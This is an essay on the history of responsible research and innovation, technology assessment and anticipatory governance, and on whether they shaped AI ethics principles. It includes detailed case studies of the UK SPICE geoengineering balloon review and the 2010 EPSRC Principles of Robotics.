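# From responsible research and innovation policy to AI ethics principles

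## Responsible innovation, technology assessment and anticipatory governance before AI

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a policy that the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, promoted from 2011. It aimed to align research and innovation with the values and needs of society while scientists and companies could still change what they were doing. Responsible innovation, a closely related academic approach, developed in Britain in the same years. Both drew on older practices, namely technology assessment, which began as scientific advice to the US Congress, and research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of human genetics. Anticipatory governance developed in the United States during the same period, out of work on nanotechnology.

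Between 2016 and 2020, governments, companies and professional bodies published many sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence. These principles address much the same concerns as earlier work on responsible innovation, technology assessment and anticipatory governance. Whether they drew on that work is harder to establish and depends on what it consisted of.

These approaches all address a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are visible, companies have invested in the technology and users depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

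Genetically modified (GM) organisms illustrate the early half of the dilemma. René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the European Commission who wrote the best-known definition of RRI, recalls in *Prospects for technology assessment in a framework of responsible research and innovation* (2012) that a number of countries first regulated them under laws on toxic substances, because officials relied on the nearest analogy. Another of his examples, in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), illustrates the late half. The Dutch government spent 15 years and 300 million euros on a national system of electronic patient records. Its developers left questions such as who owned the data and who was responsible for mistakes until the technology was mature, and in 2011 the Dutch senate rejected the project over privacy. Von Schomberg also quotes a Nokia manager's estimate that fixing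 a service already in operation typically costs a thousand times more than fixing it at the design stage. The estimate is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it conveys why people wanted to intervene early.

### Advice for legislators

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress worried that they had to vote on aeronautics and other technical matters with far worse scientific advice than the president had. In a history that runs from bioethics to the ethics of AI, Casiraghi (2023) traces the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, to this imbalance and to concern about technology and the environment. Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, usually to advise a parliament. Some members suspected regulation in disguise, so Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign for the office, stressed that it would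 only inform Congress and would leave the decisions to its members.

The US Office of Technology Assessment was first meant to warn politicians about the side effects of technologies before they occurred. Its staff soon ran into the control dilemma, as they could foresee impacts only in part. They also found that they could not supply neutral information to people making political decisions. The office therefore began to set out alternative policies and the likely consequences of each, leaving the choice to Congress. Over two decades it published hundreds of reports and gained a reputation for reliability.

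Congress still closed the office in 1995, after Republicans who wanted to cut spending and duplicated functions had won both houses. According to Casiraghi, more independence would have invited attack, but advising only on request made the office look superfluous. Critics also thought it too close to the Democrats.

By then Europe had its own versions. France set up a parliamentary office in 1983, Denmark and the Netherlands in 1986, and Germany and the United Kingdom in 1989. The European Parliament started a pilot unit, now known as STOA, in 1987, and in 1990 the European bodies formed a common network, EPTA. Some of them involved a wider range of people in assessments. In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens question experts, deliberate and report. Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, in which assessors work with developers while a design is still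 open, so that both social and technical considerations can shape it.

It is doubtful that all this had much influence, at least in Brussels. Casiraghi, relying on a 1995 study, calls technology assessment at the EU level a marginal instrument whose results politicians seldom used. The study is old and concerns the EU's own small initiatives, so it is weak evidence about the national offices in their later years.

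### Research alongside the research

The American leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, instead set up a working group on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the science and funded studies of them while the sequencing went on. From the 1990s, European funders copied the model but replaced "implications" with "aspects" (ELSA). Britain and the Netherlands each set up research programmes on genomics and society, and the EU included ELSA in its multi-year research programmes.

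European funding for ELSA research had a political purpose. Many citizens had opposed GM food in the 1990s, and Casiraghi reports that policymakers expected the research to help integrate new technologies into society as well as examine them. Scholars differ over how closely ELSA research engaged with the science itself. Casiraghi credits the American programme with trying to reach scientists early, even by placing social scientists in laboratories. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, are more critical of the European projects, which in their view mostly evaluated the risks and ethics of technologies that others had already chosen. The two judgments are compatible because Casiraghi is describing the founding idea, while Owen and colleagues are describing the projects that the EU later funded.

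### Governing without a forecast

Anticipatory governance rests on the premise that forecasts fail. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, gave the standard account in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that can act on many kinds of input to manage new knowledge-based technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase reflects the control dilemma, since it implies that society must act before a technology becomes too hard to control.

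Guston divides the capacity for anticipatory governance into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures for a technology, without claiming that any one of them will happen. Engagement means involving members of the public before they have formed firm opinions about a product. Integration means that social scientists and humanists work with natural scientists and engineers, so that questions about purpose come up during the research. The approach grew out of TA. In 2001, Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed a "real-time technology assessment" that would run alongside the science.

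Anticipatory governance was tested on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The United States was spending heavily on the field through the National Nanotechnology Initiative while its effects were almost wholly unknown. Guston's article answers three objections: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew next to nothing about it, and that scholars who work closely with technologists become complicit in their hubris. He argues that the new forums may not be a complete solution, but they include people who were excluded from earlier decisions. His argument leaves open whether any laboratory chose a different experiment as a result.

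### How RRI began

Around the turn of the century, mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry, foot and mouth disease and GM crops had all damaged public trust in scientific advice in Europe. Von Schomberg's central case is the GM soya that the American company Monsanto brought to market in the mid-1990s. Greenpeace rejected the first shipment outright when it reached Rotterdam in 1996, although by his account the group had not campaigned on GM organisms before they reached the market. National governments then adopted contradictory measures, and from 1998 Europe had a de facto moratorium. Von Schomberg blames the structure of the debate, because the rules dealt only with safety and left no place to discuss what kind of farming the technology would bring. He calls this pattern technology push and lists it with three other kinds of irresponsible innovation: neglect of ethical principles (the patient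 records), political enthusiasm that outruns the evidence (body scanners at airports), and a lack of precaution (asbestos).

Officials and researchers wanted nanotechnology to go differently. "Responsible research and innovation" was the topic of a nanotechnology workshop in December 2007. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research, including a contested clause that would hold researchers accountable for effects on present and future generations. The financial crisis of the same period prompted more discussion of responsible innovation, since complex financial products had helped to cause it.

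On 16 May 2011 the Commission's research department opened a two-day workshop on RRI in Brussels. According to Owen and colleagues, few if any of the delegates, most of them academics and science policy officials, had heard of RRI. The official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it, so the Commission had a name for the policy before it had agreed on the content. Von Schomberg, who was circulating his own proposal, supplied the wording that lasted. He published it in *Towards responsible research and innovation in the information and communication technologies* (von Schomberg, 2011), a volume he edited that drew on ten EU research projects and dealt with digital and security technologies.

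The definition calls RRI "a transparent, interactive process", so it describes a way of working and does not list approved products. The process involves "societal actors and innovators", which covers campaign groups, public authorities and citizens as well as laboratories and companies. They are to become "mutually responsive to each other". An earlier wording, "mutually responsible", appears in conference notes that Fondazione Bassetti (2011) published that May. The change matters because someone can be responsible without adjusting to others, whereas being responsive requires adjustment. The duty applies to both sides, so in von Schomberg's scheme campaigners can no longer speak only about risks and must take a position on the innovation itself.

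Von Schomberg then sets three standards by which everybody should judge the work. "(Ethical) acceptability" means compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, and with EU safety levels. "Sustainability" means contributing to the EU's goal of economic, social and environmental sustainable development. "Societal desirability" refers to further aims in the EU treaty, such as quality of life and equality between women and men. Von Schomberg chose treaty aims because, he argues, people in modern societies disagree about the good life, but their governments have democratically agreed to the treaties. The weakness of this approach is that the treaty's aims also include a highly competitive market economy, and the treaty doesn't set an order of priority for cases where competitiveness and the environment conflict.

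Von Schomberg applies these standards to "the innovation process and its marketable products" to address a gap in existing law. Regulators check products for safety, quality and efficacy, but no one formally assesses whether a product does any good, which is left to the market. The sentence ends with a purpose in brackets, "a proper embedding of scientific and technological advances in our society". Von Schomberg counts a company's decision to withdraw a product as responsible conduct, so he did not quite mean that technology will arrive in any case and society has only to make room for it, though the phrase could suggest this.

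RRI soon gained political backing. In April 2012 Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, the European commissioner for research, made it the focus of a conference in Odense, Denmark, and tied it to Horizon 2020, the EU research programme due to start in 2014. The Commission then reduced the idea to a few administrative headings called the RRI keys, including gender equality and open access.

### Four dimensions and the questions behind them

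The British version emphasized the conduct of researchers. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) described responsible innovation as "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present" for the sake of the future, and divided it into four dimensions. Each dimension would raise a different question for a team designing, for example, the hypothetical nanotechnology sensor that von Schomberg discusses, which would detect disease before symptoms appear.

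- Anticipation is the systematic attempt to think through what might happen, including what nobody intends. What will people do with a warning about a disease that has no treatment, and what will insurers do with it?
- Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions and the limits of what they know. Why have we taken for granted that earlier detection is always better?
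- Inclusion brings in people outside the usual circle of experts and sponsors. Have we asked anyone who might prefer not to know?
- Responsiveness is the capacity to change course in the light of the answers. If those people persuade us, who in this project has the authority to change the design, and is there money left to do it?

The first three questions have little effect without the fourth, because a team can anticipate, reflect and consult at length and still build exactly what it had planned.

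The British and American schools worked closely together. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, uses nearly the same four headings: anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. Its co-authors include Guston and Erik Fisher, both leading figures in anticipatory governance. In 2014 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the British framework, known as AREA (Anticipate, Reflect, Engage, Act).

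### A new name for an old practice?

These traditions share so many people and methods that the boundaries between them blur. They differ most clearly in their audience, timing and products.

| Tradition | Whom it addresses | When it acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Parliaments, and in its participatory form the public | When a technology nears a political decision; in its constructive form, during design | Reports with policy options, citizens' verdicts |
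| ELSI/ELSA research | Research funders, scientists and regulators | Alongside a funded science programme | Academic studies and advice |
| Anticipatory governance | Scientists, engineers, policymakers and publics | During research, often inside the laboratory | Scenarios, public deliberations, changed habits of work |
| RRI and responsible innovation | Funders, and through them researchers and companies | From the choice of research priorities to the market | Funding conditions, codes of conduct, joint projects |

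Some TA practitioners recognised their own work in the last row. In February 2015, PACITA, a European project on parliamentary technology assessment, presented a manifesto in Berlin, arguing that participation, forward thinking and reflexivity were already key concepts of TA and that TA should carry RRI forward. Owen and colleagues record a less friendly complaint from other critics, that RRI was "old wine in new bottles".

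Owen and colleagues defend RRI by arguing that it broke with earlier EU programmes in four ways. It was meant to steer research towards problems such as climate change and ageing, whereas its predecessors had only assessed risks. Those affected were to share responsibility for defining the problems. Companies, largely absent from the earlier programmes, had to take part. RRI also aimed to change the economic system around innovation, including the assumption that whatever sells is progress. Owen and colleagues also recall that officials had come to think ELSI-style studies inadequate for AI, robotics and brain simulation. That passage came from Robert Madelin, who ran the Commission's digital department when RRI emerged. It is useful testimony from a participant, but it appeared in 2021, when AI ethics was already a crowded field, so hindsight may have influenced the mention of AI.

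The TA practitioners had the stronger argument on methods. Von Schomberg's own list of tools for RRI includes technology assessment, foresight, the precautionary principle and codes of conduct, none of which was new. RRI's defenders were right that it was more ambitious, because an office that advises a parliament has no mandate to tell a company what it should aim to invent. But Casiraghi finds that in practice RRI had much the same problems as ELSA, beginning with its vague definition.

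### What the AI principles were, and how to test for a link

AI ethics principles are non-binding documents that list values AI should respect, typically fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and human control. Most date from 2016 to 2020. Among those who wrote them were the Université de Montréal, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, several large technology companies and a group of researchers who met at Asilomar in California. Casiraghi sees broad agreement on the values, but no accepted way to rank them when they conflict and little enforcement. He finds their closest model in bioethics, where a short list of principles has guided medical research since the late 1970s. He also remarks that the debate on AI has mostly been about how to design and use systems, and seldom about whether to build them. Under RRI, at least on paper, whether to build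 a technology remained an open question.

Resemblances between the two bodies of work are easy to find but prove little, because the vocabulary of responsible innovation is so broad. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the first ten years of the field's main journal, gives a sample of more than sixty related concepts, from technology assessment to citizen science and corporate social responsibility. de Alcântara Mendes, Lucassen and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualising and operationalising 'patient and public involvement' (PPI)*, reviewed 32 papers on mental health research with young people and still found no agreed definition of RRI. An AI document that mentions stakeholders, reflection or anticipation may have taken those words from many sources besides responsible innovation.

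The first test is whether there is a documented link, which can be a person who worked on both sides, a text that one side took from the other, a budget that paid for both, or a citation. The chapter that Owen and Stilgoe wrote with Guston and Fisher is such a link between responsible innovation and anticipatory governance. The Commission's digital department is weaker evidence. Madelin supported RRI as its director general, and the department later produced much of the Commission's work on AI, but this shows only that ideas could have passed from one to the other.

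The second test concerns consequences, for which there are three levels of evidence. Output means that somebody produced something, such as the hundreds of OTA reports. Uptake means that somebody used it, as when a congressional committee draws on a report to write a bill. Effect means that a decision or system came out differently as a result, and evidence of this is the scarcest. Von Schomberg offers the German chemical company BASF as an example of good conduct. BASF won EU authorisation to grow a GM potato in 2010, held long consultations with campaign groups, and announced in January 2012 that it would not market the crop in Europe. But by his own account, the authorisation had also stirred up the governments that opposed cultivation, and in a 2010 survey 61 percent of Europeans said that GM food made them uneasy. The consultations may have changed BASF's mind, but a company facing that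 market might also have withdrawn without them.

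## The UK research councils: a geoengineering trial and rules for robots

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research in Britain at arm's length from ministers, adopted the AREA framework in 2014. It had tried out responsible innovation on its own grants several years earlier. In 2010 it helped to organise two events on contested technologies. A workshop on geoengineering led to a plan for an outdoor experiment, which a review panel delayed and the researchers later cancelled. A retreat on robotics produced five rules for the people who make and use robots. EPSRC controlled the money for the experiment, but little supported the rules beyond the agreement of the people who wrote them.

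### A balloon, a hose and 150 litres of water

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing particles into the stratosphere, and by 2009 scientists had been speculating for about four decades about doing the same on purpose. That year the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged this method the cheapest and most effective of those proposed and recommended that the government fund research.

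EPSRC and two other councils, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, responded in March 2010 with a "sandpit", a five-day event in a hotel where researchers form teams, invent projects and review one another's ideas. The best teams receive grants. The councils liked the method because ordinary peer review is slow and tends to favour safe proposals within a single discipline. Stilgoe, who spent three years working alongside the scientists, reports in *Experiment Earth* (2015) that the organisers valued creativity over experience, so few participants had worked on geoengineering before. One of the engineers admitted to him that they had arrived knowing nothing about climate science and even less about the social and ethical side.

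One of the two winning teams proposed Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a £1.6 million project led by Matt Watson, a volcanologist at the University of Bristol. Watson's group looked for suitable particles, a group at Oxford modelled the effects on the climate, and engineers at Cambridge studied how to get the particles into the stratosphere. The idea was to use a 20-kilometre hose hanging from a giant tethered balloon.

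The engineers wanted to try a one-kilometre version over a field in Norfolk. A pump would push 150 litres of water up the hose and out of a nozzle as mist. For about five days, the team would watch how the balloon and hose moved in the wind to check its computer models. The team would learn nothing about cooling the planet from the test, which took up about a tenth of the budget. One of the mentors who guided the teams at the sandpit had suggested an outdoor experiment. The engineers doubted its scientific value, but the group thought it would attract public attention.

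Two university ethics committees saw no problem with the test. One replied that the project met its standards because it involved no animals or human subjects. Critics mostly agreed that the water was harmless but objected to the test's purpose, which such committees do not consider. Von Schomberg had found the same gap in the European debate on GM soya.

### The stage-gate

A stage-gate is a review that a project must pass before its sponsor releases money for the next step. Companies use stage-gates in product development, usually to check that a product works and will sell. Parkhill and Pidgeon, who ran public workshops on the balloon test, report that EPSRC held back its funding on the recommendation of peer reviewers. One of the sandpit mentors had also advised closer scrutiny. EPSRC consulted social scientists, including Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who were then developing the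 British version of responsible innovation. It set five criteria that reflected the dimensions of responsible innovation.

The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists, according to slides shown at the US National Academies. Macnaghten chaired it, and it met at Imperial College London on 15 June 2011.

| What the team had to show | Verdict | Further work required |
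|---|---|---|
| It had identified and managed the risks, and they were acceptable | Pass | None |
| It complied with the relevant regulations | Pass | None |
| It had communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly | Pass pending | A communications strategy, a commitment to two-way communication, and answers to "sticky questions" |
| It had described applications and impacts, and had a way to keep them under review | Pass pending | The questions to settle before the test, and a literature review covering social and ethical issues |
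| It had ways to understand the views of the public and of stakeholders | Pass pending | A map of the stakeholders, and conversations with them |

A safety officer could have handled the criteria on risk and regulation. The other three required the scientists to think and talk about a technology that did not exist yet. The panel found their work on all three incomplete.

The panel had evidence from members of the public. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half. Recruiters invited them to discuss responses to climate change and did not mention geoengineering. On the first day they learned about four geoengineering techniques. On the second they heard about the balloon, drew up questions while the experts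 were out of the room, and put them to a member of the Cambridge team.

Almost all of them would have let the test go ahead, as long as it was safe and the team was open about it. Very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Some questioned the order of the research, and one thought it was a waste of money to study how to deliver the particles before anyone knew whether the technique worked. They also wanted to know which international body would be in charge.

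Pidgeon and colleagues note that public engagement exercises often have no influence on policy because nobody is waiting for the results, but here the panel was. It accepted that the workshops met the requirement on public views, told the team to use the findings in its communication plan for people near the site, and asked it to keep its review of risks and ethics up to date. This is good evidence that the panel took up the findings. But the workshops mostly recruited people who had never heard of geoengineering, which left out campaigners who already opposed it. The panel left the SPICE team to talk to these campaigners, and the team had barely begun when the test became news.

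The day after the review, Watson (2011), in *Stagegate review*, called it exhausting but very fair, and wondered whether the team should have asked for help earlier. The review's main weakness was its timing. EPSRC had added it after the project won its grant, and the researchers did much of the extra work without extra pay. In a *Nature* article that Watson (2011) quotes at length in *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*, Macnaghten and Owen conceded that the framework should have existed before the project did. By June 2011 it was also late to ask whether the experiment was worth doing, and none of the five criteria covered that question. David Keith, an American geoengineering researcher who did not oppose the field, told the BBC that he had never understood the point of the test. He thought its aim was to make something that was already cheap slightly cheaper.

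### Postponement and cancellation

On 7 September 2011 Macnaghten advised EPSRC to postpone the test until the team had met the three outstanding criteria. A week later, with EPSRC's encouragement, the team announced the test at the British Science Festival in Bradford. *The Guardian* had already run a story about a balloon the size of Wembley stadium, and more than fifty organisations signed a petition against the experiment. On 26 September EPSRC announced that it was postponing the test.

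*Nature* reported the postponement as a response to the campaigners, but Stilgoe and Watson disagree. By Stilgoe's chronology, the decision came at a meeting on 23 September, before the campaigners' open letter arrived. The chronology also records that the SPICE team told EPSRC that day to expect such a letter, so the prospect of a protest may have made the decision easier. Macnaghten's advice is stronger evidence that the review led to the postponement, because it came before both the announcement and the letter. Watson (2011), in *Testbed delay*, also wrote that the panel had prompted the delay and that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported it. The postponement therefore counts as an effect of the review, because EPSRC held the money and took its panel's advice.

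The cancellation in May 2012 is harder to explain, partly because of a patent. Peter Davidson, an entrepreneur and former government adviser, was one of the sandpit's mentors. On 12 March 2010, three days before the sandpit opened, he applied for a patent on a balloon system for delivering particles to the stratosphere. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* also names two Cambridge engineers on the application, Chris Burgoyne and Hugh Hunt, who was a member of the SPICE team.

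Davidson told the journalist Daniel Cressey that EPSRC knew he might have some intellectual property and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. But in *Canceled*, another mentor, Tim Kruger, told Cressey that he had not known about the application and was unhappy to learn of it later. Watson and others on the team found out only in September 2011. According to Stilgoe, the application came to light while the team was preparing its answers to the "sticky questions" the panel had asked for, so the review helped to expose the problem.

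Two EPSRC members investigated and found no evidence that anyone had used their position to direct public money for their own benefit, but they accepted that an observer could have perceived a conflict of interest. The SPICE partners rewrote their collaboration agreement so that nobody could patent or profit from the project's results.

The people involved gave different reasons for calling off the test. Watson (2012), in *Testbed news*, listed three. First, no international rules existed for such experiments, and Watson personally thought the test somewhat premature, though many colleagues disagreed. Second, the patent application was a potentially serious conflict of interest. Third, resolving both issues would take time, and because the test was meant to inform the computer models, it would lose its value as the project ran on, so any further delay amounted to cancellation.

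In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, Hunt said that EPSRC, the funder, had never given the go-ahead and that the team was tired of waiting. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the sandpit, said in the same piece that the project had never cleared the stage-gate, which was reason enough to postpone the trial. Pidgeon and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the trial ended "primarily" because of the patent.

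These accounts all come from people with an interest in the outcome. Hunt was named on the patent and had reason to stress the slow funder, while Watson had been taken by surprise and had reason to stress the patent. Stilgoe had council funding and worked closely with Macnaghten and Owen. Still, the accounts fit together fairly well. The lack of rules cannot explain the timing, since there were none when the team proposed the test in 2010. The patent was the new element, and it damaged trust within the team and gave opponents an obvious argument. Together with the missing rules, it made the delay caused by the review permanent. But it could stop the experiment only because the balloon was still on the ground. Without the review, the team might well have flown the balloon before the dispute became public.

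The effect was also narrow, since the rest of SPICE continued. Hunt said that the Cambridge engineers would instead use kites to study how wind affects a tether.

*Nature*'s *A charter for geoengineering* (2012), an editorial on the episode, addressed the lack of rules for the field. Researchers at Oxford had drawn up principles in 2010, including public participation in decisions and open publication of results. The editorial described these as excellent but too vague to guide a particular experiment. The stage-gate was more specific, because a panel had to apply its criteria to a single balloon trial and decide whether it could go ahead.

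### Five rules for people who make robots

In September 2010, six months after the sandpit, EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) invited a group of experts to a retreat on robotics. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who attended, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the organisers worried the British public might reject robots as it had rejected GM food, which they saw as a severe threat to the economy. The organisers had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so they wrote one on the last day. They extended some of the explanations by consensus after the meeting.

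The text has fourteen authors. Besides roboticists and computer scientists they include Lilian Edwards, a law professor, Tom Sorell, a philosopher, Mick Wallis, a scholar of performance, and Geoff Pegman, from a robotics company. Vivienne Parry chaired the workshop. EPSRC put the result on its website in 2011, and it first appeared in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*. They gave each rule in a semi-legal version and a plainer one, followed by a commentary. In substance the rules are:

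1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that ensure they are safe and secure.
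4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not use an illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and should let people see that the robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues were responding to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They say these laws would not work in practice, because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand instructions. Their more basic objection is that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for behaving well, when a robot is a tool and laws can bind only the people who design, sell and use it. Robin Murphy and David Woods had moved only partly in this direction in 2009. Of their three laws, listed in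 Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*, one applies to the humans who deploy a robot and two still apply to the robot.

The practical concern behind the rules was that companies or governments might blame the machine. In Bryson's example, someone whose house is hit by a car can trace the owner through the number plate even if the car is empty, and should be able to do the same with a robot. The drafters therefore preferred the British system for cars, which have a registered keeper, to the one for dogs, which at the time did not. A register would help an injured person begin to find out who was responsible, although the designer and user might share the blame.

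Two of the rules were compromises. Bryson writes that most of those present wanted to keep robots from killing altogether, but armies already used them as weapons, and the group feared it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The rule made an exception for national security but still banned robot weapons in civilian life. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock.

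The rule about deception took the longest to word. Boden and colleagues accepted that a robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet, and that it may sometimes be desirable for a robot to seem intelligent. They worried that a manufacturer might claim the toy has needs and charge its attached owner for meeting them. They wanted anyone who deals with a robot to be able to find out what it really is, but did not settle how to make this possible.

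Seven broader messages accompany the rules. The first is that robots can do great good and that responsible research should be encouraged. The next three are that bad practice harms the whole field, that roboticists should address obvious public concerns, and that they should show commitment to the best standards. The last three are that researchers should work with experts from law, the social sciences, philosophy and the arts, consider whether some things should not be openly available, and contact journalists who publish errors.

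Much of this concerns the reputation of roboticists. To explain why bad practice hurts everyone, the authors warned that roboticists could end up like GM scientists, whose statements to the press, they wrote, no longer had any effect. Bryson says openly that the government wanted to shift media attention towards the safety of robots, and that it was the academics who insisted on human responsibility and honesty towards users.

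The group wrote that the spirit of responsible innovation was mostly already present among roboticists. The phrase was therefore in use at EPSRC's events before the European Commission's 2011 workshop on RRI, but this does not show that the rules came out of the responsible innovation tradition. The group anticipated some problems and brought several disciplines together. Unlike the SPICE workshops, it did not include lay citizens, and nobody had the job of changing or stopping a robotics project that broke the rules.

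### The 2016 re-evaluation

On 4 April 2016 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour, the main British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield to reconsider the Principles. According to *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017), contributors had to judge whether the Principles were correct about robots and people, covered all the important issues, and were useful to developers, users and lawmakers. Tony Prescott chaired the workshop, and two of the original authors, Bryson and Alan Winfield, helped organise it.

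Fourteen people or groups submitted commentaries. Participants then voted on fourteen possible amendments, additions or reflections and, according to Prescott and Szollosy, adopted nine. Their breakdown of the votes shows only seven majorities, so the exact number adopted is uncertain. The participants agreed unanimously that the Principles should be amended through a "thorough and inclusive process".

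Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the Principles. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that the rules overlapped, were probably insufficient, and were out of touch with the real challenges of future research. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, raised an objection that is hard to meet by amending the rules. He argued that the Principles had failed to last because the people at the retreat did not start with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human.

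According to a University of Oxford summary of her commentary, the philosopher Paula Boddington raised more practical difficulties. Whether a robot is safe depends on its task, which can be hard to specify when the robot is one part of a larger system of people and machines. A robot may be safe as a product but unsafe in a particular care home. She therefore suggested that the Principles might need to separate the ethics of designing a robot from the ethics of using it. The Principles' reliance on existing law was also open to question, because the law may need to develop.

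Some roboticists attacked the rule on deception, arguing that a companion robot may relieve loneliness only if its user believes it cares. Bryson replied that this should be tested by experiment. People become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly have no mind, so attachment seems unlikely to require deception. If experiments showed that it did, people could weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Others objected that a robot might one day be more than a machine. Bryson answered that AI is by definition something people make, and that if its nature ever changed, makers could satisfy the rule by telling people what it had become.

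Bryson also defended the difficulty of changing the text. She argued that a policy should work like a rudder and be replaced only by one that took at least as much effort to make. Her argument is fair up to a point, but the Principles came from one retreat and a final day of drafting, so matching that effort would not be hard. The drafters republished them in 2017 with only minor corrections and said that revision was not their purpose.

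There is solid evidence that people took up the Principles. Boden and colleagues report that BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporates them. A 2015 article on research priorities for AI by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark also cites them. Bryson adds that standards boards and parliamentary inquiries heard about them, though in 2016 she had not yet found a way to turn them into law. None of this is evidence that a company changed or withdrew a robot because of the Principles.

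In a note added in 2023, Bryson claimed that the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are essentially the same as the five British rules. Four correspond fairly closely, on rights, safety, transparency and accountability, but the OECD has a principle on human wellbeing where the British had a rule on weapons. Bryson names no person or text that brought the rules to the OECD, and a group worried about powerful machines could easily arrive at these headings independently. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the British rules influenced the OECD's principles, though their link to BS 8611 is documented.

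### AREA and guidance on AI

AREA grew out of SPICE. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote an outline framework for EPSRC in 2012, which became their 2013 article on the four dimensions. Macnaghten had chaired the panel for the balloon trial, Owen had been an adviser, and Stilgoe had been the social scientist working with the team. AREA turns their dimensions into instructions to researchers: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

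Owen was also a link between this work and Brussels. *Responsible Innovation*, a case study written for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's official assessment of university research, records that he attended a European Commission expert meeting in March 2011, before the Commission made RRI part of its plans for Horizon 2020. Universities write such case studies to demonstrate their influence, but attendance at a meeting is a modest claim that is easy to check.

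AREA is EPSRC policy, so it covers computer science along with the rest of the council's portfolio, and therefore much academic research on AI. It is looser than the stage-gate, because EPSRC expects researchers to work out for themselves how to apply the four verbs and does not convene a panel with criteria for each project. EPSRC's adoption of AREA is good evidence of uptake, as is its use by the Human Brain Project, a large European programme. Evidence of effect would be a grant that EPSRC refused, or a project that a team redesigned, because of AREA. SPICE is not an example, because the balloon test was over before the policy began.

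The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, applied the approach in its advice to public bodies. David Leslie, who wrote the institute's 2019 guide to AI ethics for the public sector, and his colleagues ask officials to "CARE and Act": consider context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, positionality (how people's own background shapes what they notice) and power, engage inclusively, and act responsibly. The last four maxims use AREA's verbs, and the guidance cites RRI as their source.

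If a local council team wanted software to help decide which families a social worker should visit, following the maxims would mean finding out how the service works now and what happens to a family that the software flags by mistake. The team would have to ask whose idea of risk it is using, talk to families and social workers before buying anything, and be willing to change the plan. Like the Principles of Robotics, the maxims are only advice. EPSRC held the money for the balloon, but the institute does not hold the council's budget, so whether the plan changes depends on the official in charge.

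AHRC, which co-hosted the robotics retreat, has continued to fund such work through Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme led from the University of Edinburgh. BRAID's survey of responsible AI in the UK can help to show who is working on the subject and what hinders them, but it is not designed to establish whether their work changed a particular system. The Turing Institute's direction has meanwhile changed. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair calling for a focus on defence and national security, which makes support for its work on ethics in public services less certain.

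NERC, one of SPICE's funders, still uses the vocabulary of RRI. It commissioned a new public dialogue on sunlight reflection from the company Hopkins Van Mil and said this reflected its commitment to responsible research and innovation (NERC, 2026). The accompanying research uses models. In *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, UK Research and Innovation, the body that now unites the research councils, states that nobody will deploy the technology as part of the programme. NERC also intends to develop a framework for research on sunlight reflection with its grant holders, the government and ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research. Fourteen years earlier, Watson had given the lack of agreed rules as a reason for cancelling the balloon test.

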